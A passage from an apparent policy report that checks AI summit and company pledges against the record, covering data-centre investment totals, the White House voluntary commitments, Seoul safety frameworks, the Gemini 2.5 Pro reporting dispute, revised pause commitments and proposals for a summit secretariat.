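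None of these rates applies directly to the pledges in Paris or New Delhi, so multiplying €109 billion by 1.4% would not give a sound forecast. Amazon and Microsoft have built data centres for two decades and can pay for them out of their own cash flow, while many of the companies that signed in Gujarat were small and had little to lose by signing. A pledge from a fund that names no site is more like the Gujarat memoranda. The base rates are best used as a starting estimate, which evidence of land, power and contracts can raise, sometimes substantially.

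Even projects that start are often late. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects of all kinds, found that only 8.5% of those in his database met both their budget and their schedule. American data centres also face local opposition. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. This total uses the sums developers announced, and it counts a project delayed by six months the same as one that permanently loses its permit.

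### Slow grids, and money that goes elsewhere

Companies have a good defence for many of these delays, because building a data centre is now much faster than connecting it to the grid. More than 800 gigawatts of projects were waiting for a connection in Britain, according to Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns*. That is more than ten times Great Britain's peak winter demand. Many of these projects will never be built, but they hold places ahead of others that would be.

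The government estimates that Britain will need about 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, and Clark and colleagues estimate that it now has about 2. Closing the gap means adding a gigawatt a year, half of current capacity. The BT project would supply about a third of one per cent of the missing 4 gigawatts. Industry groups blame the grid and energy prices, which a company like Nscale cannot control, and the Commons Library briefing gives some support to both complaints.

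This defence justifies the delays better than it justifies the original promises. Long grid queues were well known in 2025, so companies could have announced a range of dates or made their pledges conditional on a grid connection. Ministers could have published that condition alongside the sum pledged. Readers would then have known in September 2025 that the Loughton project depended on the grid, and its delay would have been disappointing but not scandalous.

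A company that misses a pledge in one country may still have spent the money elsewhere. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, well over 50% more than in 2024, and planned to spend far more in 2026. Most of the increase went into AI, though not all of the spending did. Data-centre investment has been plentiful worldwide, so it is wrong to conclude from Loughton or Stargate UK that AI companies only pretend to spend.

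Companies often care less about where their chips run than when they start running. Chips that can't run in Essex can run in Portugal, and a developer loses little by moving them before it has built anything. Location was essential to the British government, which wanted computing power under its own laws. The Portuguese campus doesn't provide that, however many chips it has. A growing worldwide total is therefore good evidence that the companies weren't bluffing, but it doesn't help a town that is still waiting for its data centre.

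Mount Pleasant, the Wisconsin village that prepared for Foxconn's display factory, did eventually get a large investment. Microsoft began buying land there in 2023 and the next year announced a $3.3 billion AI data-centre project on part of the area set aside for the factory. The roads and utilities that local governments had paid for turned out to be useful. But the investment came years late and from a different company, and a data centre needs far fewer workers than the factory Foxconn had promised.

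## Whether AI safety pledges were kept

Safety pledges are harder to check than pledges to build data centres. Reporters can visit a building site, but they can't watch a company test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers who track safety pledges depend on what the companies publish, so most of their figures measure disclosure at least as much as safety.

### The White House commitments of 2023

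Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their behaviour up to the end of 2024.

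Much of the White House text was too vague to score directly. In one sentence, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The researchers split this into four yes-or-no questions and decided what would count as a yes. To pass on trust and safety teams, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had given the team adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Splitting all eight commitments this way produced 30 questions, or 480 answers for the 16 companies.

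Two of the researchers answered each question separately, citing a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the whole group discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, which may explain part of its low score. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later.

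The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and none earned all three points. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores support the lower figure. Three companies earned two points each and the remaining two must have earned one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or 16.7%. The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it is inflated because half the companies had no models that produce either and passed automatically.

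#### Why the study could score only disclosure

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero on any of the other seven may have done nothing, or may have kept its promise without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had deliberately released, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue this is fair because every company could raise its score by publishing more.

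Companies have the strongest case for silence on security, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But a company can say that it has a programme for detecting disloyal employees without describing how it works, and only Anthropic did so.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave a company credit for publishing a policy even if it didn't follow the policy, and for taking a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against that step. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The true share of promises kept could therefore be above or below 53%.

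The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The same problem arises in judging whether investment is additional, when a government takes credit for a data centre that a company was already planning. Comparing the 16 companies with developers that signed nothing would help a little, but the companies willing to sign were probably more careful to begin with.

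Checking safety pledges against companies' disclosures has since become harder. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the transparency of the large models behind most AI products declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a document by a known date, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, keeps the list on which most published counts rely. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the 20 signatories as follows:

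| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something related (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing AI governance; Samsung, a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

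About a dozen of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks by the time the Paris summit closed, counting a draft from xAI. Several published theirs in the last days before the deadline, which suggests the date mattered to them. A week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, still concluded that the companies had fallen short. It judged only the 16 original signatories, so its results aren't directly comparable with counts out of 20.

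The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also by METR, still counts twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that eight of the 20 companies had failed to honour their commitment, adding IBM and Samsung to the six companies that had published nothing. Eight is the better count, because the companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and neither a summary of existing practice nor a policy for phones does that.

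The most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, but only seven of them are Seoul signatories, so it leaves out the other companies that signed. Zhipu and Mistral still had not published a framework by then, 16 months after the deadline.

Mistral has published no framework, but it also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires one for the AI Office. It may therefore have written one that only European officials can read. That would satisfy the code but not its Seoul promise to publish one. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This may be a good reason to write a different kind of framework, but it hardly justifies publishing none.

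The six include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul text, but in December 2024 they were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese set of commitments, promising to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

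### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a document called a safety framework and leave out what it promised to put in. METR's December 2025 comparison shows which frameworks have the thresholds and the promises to stop that the companies agreed to in Seoul:

- Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's do not.
- Nine say when the company would stop a deployment. Magic's, Cohere's and Nvidia's do not.
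- Eight say when it would stop development. Naver's, Cohere's, Amazon's and xAI's do not.

Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. That is half of those that published and fewer than a third of those that signed. Some of the gaps reflect different businesses, although the companies all signed the same text. Cohere, for example, sells models to other companies, and its framework is mostly about malware, illegal discrimination and similar harms.

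A framework can contain every promised part but have little substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies never promised to meet the standards of the nuclear industry, which had decades of accidents and regulation to learn from, so these low figures don't mean that they kept only 18% of their Seoul promises. Stelling and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, a framework that combines the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

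More seriously, most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the thresholds depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions, so an outsider can't tell when a model has crossed one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so it isn't clear that anyone inside them is checking either.

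### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is hardest to check whether a company kept its promises when it released a model. The best-documented dispute began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a safety report. Within days, Google had offered the model to all the hundreds of millions of people who used its free service.

According to TIME's account of what followed, a Google manager said on 3 April that there was no report because the release was experimental, and that the company had already run safety tests. Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its testing, 22 days after the release. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added 17 pages on specific evaluations. The evaluations found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but not yet dangerous ones. The added pages also mentioned outside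 testers without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to AISI only after releasing it in March.

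#### Which promises Google broke

Whether a pledge was kept depends on the clause. Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and told Fortune (2025) in April that the model in question had undergone "pre-release testing". None of its accusers has shown otherwise. On this clause, even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of the commitment by reporting late and leaving out external testing.

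Google had also promised to be open with the public about how it carried out the commitments. The text set no deadline, so a report after 22 days doesn't clearly break the promise. But the delay defeated much of the report's purpose, because millions of people were using the model before they could read about its risks. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse, since an experiment open to everyone exposes the public to the same risks as a finished product.

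PauseAI's best argument concerns Google's promise to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments help to assess the risks. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether AISI had been involved, and the answer isn't in the reports Google published up to June. Google said nothing about governments' involvement for five months, although governments are the first example given in the clause. It could reply that it had promised only a general account of its process and had mentioned outside testers since 28 April, but that would excuse only the missing names.

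By late August Google had given the explanation it owed, naming AISI and three private testers. On the evidence, it kept its promise to test, kept its promise to report but did so late and in stages, and failed for five months to explain the role of governments. "Violated" is a fair word for that last failure but too broad for Google's record on the commitments as a whole.

Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. PauseAI told TIME it had singled out Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

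By calling a release "experimental" or "not a frontier model", a company decides for itself whether its promise applies, at a time when an exception would be convenient. Since January 2026 this has been harder in California, where a large developer must publish its report on a new frontier model no later than the model's release.

#### Releases where companies did act

The Gemini dispute was mainly about reporting. It didn't test the more important promise, to withhold a dangerous model, because Google had concluded that Gemini wasn't dangerous enough. Anthropic's actions provide some evidence on that promise. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold in its framework, and Zhang and colleagues report that it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. These made the model harder to steal or trick into giving dangerous answers. In 2026 Anthropic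 restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. That shows a company holding back a product, but it doesn't prove that the framework was the reason.

Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word on whether they kept their pledges. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice. The institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. A company that is building new safeguards can honestly say the work is in progress, but these three had released many frontier models since the deadline.

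### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. Anthropic had published one version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it signed the Seoul text. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, five of them from 2026. Most revisions are harmless, and some make a framework stricter, but version 3.0, of February 2026, was a major retreat because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate.

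According to the Future of Life Institute, three other companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, some by adding conditions about what competitors do. The four companies are among the six whose frameworks had all the promised parts in December 2025. The institute didn't assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to treat its grades as opinions, but it matters less for the claim about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

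Anthropic argued in its defence that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, it loses influence and customers, and the dangerous model is built anyway. This argument has force. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. But competition was just as visible in May 2024, when the companies promised not to develop or deploy such a model "at all" and made no exception for what rivals did. A promise that depends on everyone else stopping is different from the 2024 one and much less likely to take effect.

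Stelling and colleagues warn that making commitments conditional on competitors' behavior could also lower standards across the industry. Suppose three developers each promise to keep their safeguards at least as strong as those of their weakest competitor. If one relaxes its safeguards, the other two may follow without breaking their promises.

Whether rewriting a framework breaks the Seoul pledge depends on which promise the company has changed. The Seoul text allows a company to revise its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons, so a company may move a threshold if it explains why. But the companies promised in the Seoul text itself not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold, so they can't withdraw that promise by editing their own documents. A developer that gives up pausing has announced that it might not keep the promise, but it hasn't yet broken it, since it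 may never build a model that it can't make safe. Contract law calls such an announcement anticipatory breach and lets the other party treat the contract as broken before the due date. Nobody holds such a right under the Seoul commitments, but observers can still record the announcement.

Trackers need the old versions of a developer's safety framework to judge whether it kept its promises. Suppose a developer promises in 2025 to withhold any model that scores above 20% on a test of hacking skill. Its next model scores 25%, and a week before the release the developer raises the limit to 30% and publishes a paragraph of reasons. The release complies with the framework in force that day but violates the one in force when the developer built the model. A tracker that uses only the latest version would count the promise as kept, so a company could improve its score by lowering its standards before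 a release.

New evidence can justify a higher limit, for instance if it shows that the test exaggerates what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell such a correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons. A change is also more believable if it is made months before any model approaches the limit than if it is made the week before a launch.

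### Who checks on governments

Almost all this tracking concerns companies, including the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which sounds the most like a check on governments. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting answers to a long questionnaire on how developers apply the code. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

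Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports. The three Chinese companies had not, and neither had Meta, xAI and Mistral, although those three are based in G7 countries. Companies write their own answers, so a report is evidence of what a company says it does. It is still more useful than a press release because every company answers the same questions, which lets readers compare the answers.

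The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto does score governments. After each G7 summit it selects some of the leaders' commitments and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. It then converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

If four of the eight members (seven countries and the EU) comply fully with a promise on AI, three comply in part and one fails, their scores of +1, 0 and −1 average 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, which converts to about 69%. Only half the members fully kept the promise, but the percentage is higher because partial compliance counts as 50%.

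Governments can also score well under this method by making easy promises, since a government can fully comply with a promise to encourage discussion by holding a conference. But unlike at the AI summits, a group outside the governments writes down in advance what would count as keeping each promise, and does so again the next year.

No official body audits the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and many of their passages, such as those that only "take note of" something, would be impossible to check. A few promises were specific enough to check, and the results are mixed. The scientific report on AI safety that governments asked for at Bletchley appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and a second edition came out before the New Delhi summit. In Seoul, ministers aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk, for discussion before the French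 summit. The Paris statement, which 61 countries endorsed, contains no thresholds, though officials may have discussed some in private.

### The promises of 2026

It is too early to say whether the developers who signed the New Delhi commitments have kept them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* says that they promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI by the next summit, which opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027.

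Publication alone will be weak evidence when the date comes, because some developers can keep the promise without changing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI were already releasing figures on how people use their models in 2025, before the commitments existed. The smaller signatories, such as the Indian companies Gnani AI and Soket, will be a better test, since a first report from one of them would be new information. The reports would also be more useful if they used the same categories. If one company counts conversations and another counts users, a policymaker can't add their figures together.

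The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have a much closer deadline. By 5 December they had agreed to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the month. After nearly ten weeks, the visible result was this timetable. None of its dates had passed, so the companies had not broken their commitments, but a timetable is not evidence that they kept them.

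The earlier studies provide a baseline for judging the accord's effect. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing mechanisms. If Google DeepMind and Meta each name an auditor by 31 December and say what the auditor may examine, the accord will have produced something they lacked when the institute assessed them. An announcement from Anthropic alone would show much less, because the institute had already credited it with such commitments.

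### A permanent secretariat

Each summit has had a different host with different priorities, and no host has been required to follow up on the previous summit's promises. One proposed remedy is a permanent secretariat, a small staff that would serve every host in turn. It would keep a list of all the promises, ask governments and companies about their progress before each summit, and publish the answers and the names of those who didn't reply.

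METR, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and a few university researchers have done nearly all the tracking so far. They judged different companies by different standards, and none of them can require a company to answer. Four of the nine companies in the institute's index did not respond to its survey. Companies would find it harder to ignore a letter from an office that 90 governments had set up.

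A secretariat would make it harder, but not impossible, to evade safety pledges. It would have only the powers that governments gave it, and governments that want vague declarations are unlikely to create a strong one. Its staff would have to get along with the states that paid their salaries, so its reports would probably be polite. It would also have no better access to companies' internal information than Wang and colleagues had.

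The Gemini dispute shows the limits of what a secretariat could do. British officials must have known whether their own institute had tested the model before its release, but reporters had to wait until August for Google to tell them. A secretariat would have helped only if its rules had required Britain or Google to publish that information.

The four Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, had no permanent secretariat. At the first, about 30 countries made 67 promises of their own, such as Ukraine's promise to give up its highly enriched uranium. By the second summit two years later, they had carried out about 80% of them, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Many of the promises were easy, and some governments promised what they had already planned. But most promises were for specific actions, and the leaders knew they would meet again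 and have to report. If the AI summits produced promises like that, a short progress report from each signatory might be enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies do something similar by publicly reporting, six months after they sign, what they have done about each commitment.

Other proposals go much further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants. The agency would grow out of the summits and the network of national safety institutes. Governments would first agree on safeguards at the summits, then the agency would monitor whether countries complied and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without its approval couldn't import the most advanced chips.

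Unlike a secretariat, this design includes a penalty that governments would fear. It also depends on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and whose delegation in New Delhi rejected centralised oversight. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an alternative in September: an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. That organisation can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. An AI body would lack this power if companies could leave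 whenever they liked. It could, however, examine unreleased models, which no summit secretariat is likely to be allowed to do.

A secretariat is still worth having if it is cheap and its task is narrow. It could ask the same questions every year and preserve the exact text of each promise and every later version of each framework, so that no company or government could quietly replace an old promise with an easier one. That would settle some of the simpler disputes, such as whether eight companies or six failed to publish, but it would do little about promises too vague to score.

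## How to read a summit announcement

Until a secretariat exists, readers have to check promises themselves, often on the day of the announcement and with little more than a press release. Nine questions can help. An announcement often contains several promises, so it is best to separate them and ask the questions about each.

1. Who promises? Look for whoever says "we will". A minister who says that companies will invest has only forecast what others will do.
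2. To whom is it owed? If the answer is "the public" or "the world", there is usually nobody who can demand that the promisor keep it.
3. What act would count as keeping it? An outsider can recognise a published report or a finished building, but not "strengthened" cooperation.
4. By what date? A promise without a date can never be late.
5. Who can observe it? For a safety test inside a company, perhaps only the staff who run it.
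6. What follows a breach? It may be a fine, a lawsuit, bad publicity or nothing.
7. Can the promisor withdraw alone? A company can drop a pledge whenever it likes, but it can leave a lease early only if the lease or the landlord allows it.
8. Is it new? The promisor may have announced it before, or the law may already require it.
9. Does it reduce a risk from AI, or only add capacity, meaning chips, buildings and power?

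Asking these questions in order saves work. If nobody in particular has promised anything, as with the Dumfries House Principles, readers can skip the rest. If no act would count as keeping or breaking a promise, even a large penalty is worthless. Credibility isn't on the list because readers judge it from the answers, mainly those about observation, consequences and withdrawal.

Suppose a minister at a future summit announces "€40 billion in commitments to safe and sovereign AI". According to the press release, companies had announced €15 billion of this a year earlier. A fund will invest "up to" €10 billion, and a developer has signed a memorandum of understanding for €5 billion. The remaining €10 billion is rent under newly signed leases. Further down, one company says it will spend €20 million on outside testing of its models by the following June.

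Only the leases are both new and binding, and they make up a quarter of the total. The fund's money and the memorandum may turn into contracts later, so they are worth checking again in a year. None of the €40 billion is for making AI safer. The separate €20 million for testing is, but it equals 0.05% of that total, and it is the only thing in the press release that justifies the word "safe". A reader who cares about safety should ask most of their remaining questions about the testing money, starting with who the testers are and whether they may publish what they find.

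### Why a binding promise may do nothing for safety

The last question is separate from whether a promise binds, because a legal duty can concern any subject. A typical lease contains no safety condition, and some voluntary texts ask for more than the laws do. There are therefore four combinations:

| | Meant to reduce a risk from AI | Only adds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework | A signed data-centre lease |
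| Not binding | The White House promise to hire outside auditors | Reliance's $110 billion pledge |

Ranking these only by how binding they are puts the lease above the audit promise, which is the right order for a supplier deciding whether to hire more staff. But someone worried about dangerous models would gain more from a voluntary audit that actually takes place than from a lease the tenant cannot break.

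The table leaves out promises that neither add capacity nor directly reduce risk. One example is the New Delhi commitment to publish usage data, which reduces risk only if somebody learns from the data where AI is causing harm.

### Five promises compared

| Question | Reliance's pledge | New Delhi usage-data commitment | White House audit promise | Statutory duty to publish a safety framework (California) | Signed data-centre lease |
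|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Reliance | 13 AI developers | Six AI companies | Nobody; the state imposes the duty on large developers | The tenant |
| To whom is it owed? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The state | The landlord |
| What act would count as keeping it? | Spending $110 billion | Publishing anonymised usage data | Hiring an outside auditor or evaluator | Publishing a framework and following it | Paying the rent |
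| By what date? | Within seven years | The Geneva summit, June 2027 | 31 December 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | On the dates in the lease |
| Who can observe it? | Readers of its accounts, in part; visitors to the sites | Anyone | Anyone, if the companies name their auditors; the boards receive the findings | Anyone can read the framework; mostly insiders know whether the company follows it | The landlord; readers of a listed tenant's accounts, in part |
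| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Criticism | No stated consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | A lawsuit for the rent |
| Can the promisor withdraw alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though it can rewrite its framework | Only if the lease allows it |
| Is it new? | Partly; building had already begun | Not for Anthropic and OpenAI | Less so for Anthropic | Not for companies that had signed in Seoul | Only if no earlier total included it |
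| Risk or capacity? | Capacity | Neither directly | Risk | Risk | Capacity |

The answers don't add up to a score. The usage-data commitment does well on the act, the date and the observer, mainly because it requires so little. A promise to withhold dangerous models would do worse on all three but would matter far more if companies kept it.

Some of the answers will also change. The White House audit promise is due within weeks, while Reliance's answers will depend on several years of its accounts.

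### Public money for safety institutes

The five promises in the table are fairly easy to sort because each concerns either money for capacity or a rule about conduct. A government's promise to fund an AI safety institute is harder to sort because the money pays for governance.

Britain promised an initial £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on large AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government said it would keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. In 2025 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, fewer than three of which had passed by late 2026. The US Congress made "up to" $10 million available for a similar institute in 2024.

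The institutes' budgets clearly count as safety commitments by purpose, because the institutes test models and study how they fail. But they can be withdrawn like investment pledges, since a government can cut next year's budget and no researcher or citizen can sue for the difference. Parliament approves British spending one year at a time, so a promise that runs to 2030 is only a statement of intent for most of that period. Only the contracts an institute has already signed with its staff and suppliers are binding.

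Public budgets are easier to follow than most private pledges, because departments publish accounts and auditors check them. The purpose of the spending is harder to track. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it more towards crime and national security. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute can therefore receive all the money it was promised but do different work from what people expected at the start.

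Safety budgets are also tiny compared with investment totals. Adding £66 million to the £31 billion package announced during Trump's state visit to Britain would have increased it by 0.2%. A safety budget is practically invisible in a headline total, which is a good reason to report it separately.

### Current AI and ROOST

Two funds launched in Paris also combine money with a public purpose, but private donors pay for part of the work. Jackson (2025) reports in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that Current AI, the foundation for public-interest AI that Macron introduced there, had $400 million in backing from the French government, Google, philanthropies and others. Its areas include health, linguistic diversity and science as well as trust and safety.

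Given that breadth, the last question is best answered for each of Current AI's grants separately. A grant for health data may be an excellent use of money without making AI safer, while a grant for tools that reveal how a model works could make it safer. The $400 million figure dates from the launch, and a donor's pledge can be anything from a signed agreement to a remark on stage. To learn what the donors have paid since, a reader needs the foundation's accounts and a list of grants with amounts.

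ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is smaller and easier to judge. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched it to give companies free, open-source software for finding, reviewing and reporting child sexual abuse material. According to Jackson, it had raised more than $27 million by the time of the summit. Its promise is specific enough to check, since anyone can download open-source software and see whether it works. Within nine months, in October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models that sort content according to a platform's own safety rules. ROOST helped to test the models and build a community around them.

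ROOST reduces a real harm, but only part of that harm comes from AI. People shared such material long before image generators made the problem worse, and the tools look for it whether a person or an AI made it. A strict reader might therefore call ROOST online safety rather than AI safety. Still, few of the Paris promises had such a definite protective purpose. ROOST does not address loss of control or biological weapons, so it does not count as something Paris did about those risks.

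### InvestAI

The EU's InvestAI programme is the largest of the mixed cases, and its total combines promises that differ greatly in firmness. Von der Leyen announced in Paris that it would "mobilise" €200 billion. Science|Business (2025) breaks this down into €50 billion that the EU planned to invest and a private pledge of €150 billion, both over five years.

The private pledge of €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The day after the group announced it, Silicon Republic's *Key takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (2025) described the money as "already mobilised", added the EU's €50 billion and France's €109 billion, and reported that pledges at the summit had crossed €300 billion. That sum is right only if no investor appears in both the French and the European totals, which nobody could check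 without a list of who had promised what to the initiative.

Later in 2025, *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, quoted a spokeswoman for the Champions who wrote that "key capital allocators stand ready to activate €150 billion" but gave no further details. EU officials declined several requests to discuss their progress in finding contributors. "Stand ready" specifies no action or date, so the €150 billion, three-quarters of the programme, fails the third question.

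Parts of the €50 billion are firmer, but only some of it is new. The European Commission (2025) said at the launch that its initial funding would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, and that the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. Von der Leyen said of €10 billion for "AI factories" (smaller computing centres attached to public supercomputers) that "this is not a promise – it is happening right now". That was a fair description, but the programme was already under way, so the summit didn't produce it.

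#### What had happened to the gigafactories

The best test of InvestAI is its plan for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models. At launch, the plan was for four gigafactories and a €20 billion fund. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion* (2025) calls this "another" €20 billion, but it was part of InvestAI's €200 billion. When the EU invited bids on 30 July 2026, it planned up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

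Most of that public money depends on decisions that governments haven't taken. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget for the first phase. It envisages a further €4 billion for expansion, but only if the member states and the European Parliament adopt a post-2027 budget that includes it. Participating states must at least match both sums, which brings the total to the €10 billion. The EU's firm contribution in July was therefore about 3% of the advertised €30 billion.

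That €1 billion is a promise by the EU and the states to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running. The private partners have to finance the construction. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. For equipment worth €2 billion, the EU would buy at most €340 million of computing time, and the states would buy at least as much as the EU. This protects taxpayers well, because a company gets no public money unless it builds. The public promise is also strong once the contracts exist, because the operator can then hold the buyers to it.

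Bidders for a binding public contract can support their bids partly with non-binding documents. They have to show that they will find other customers, and Open Future notes that letters of intent and memoranda of understanding count towards this.

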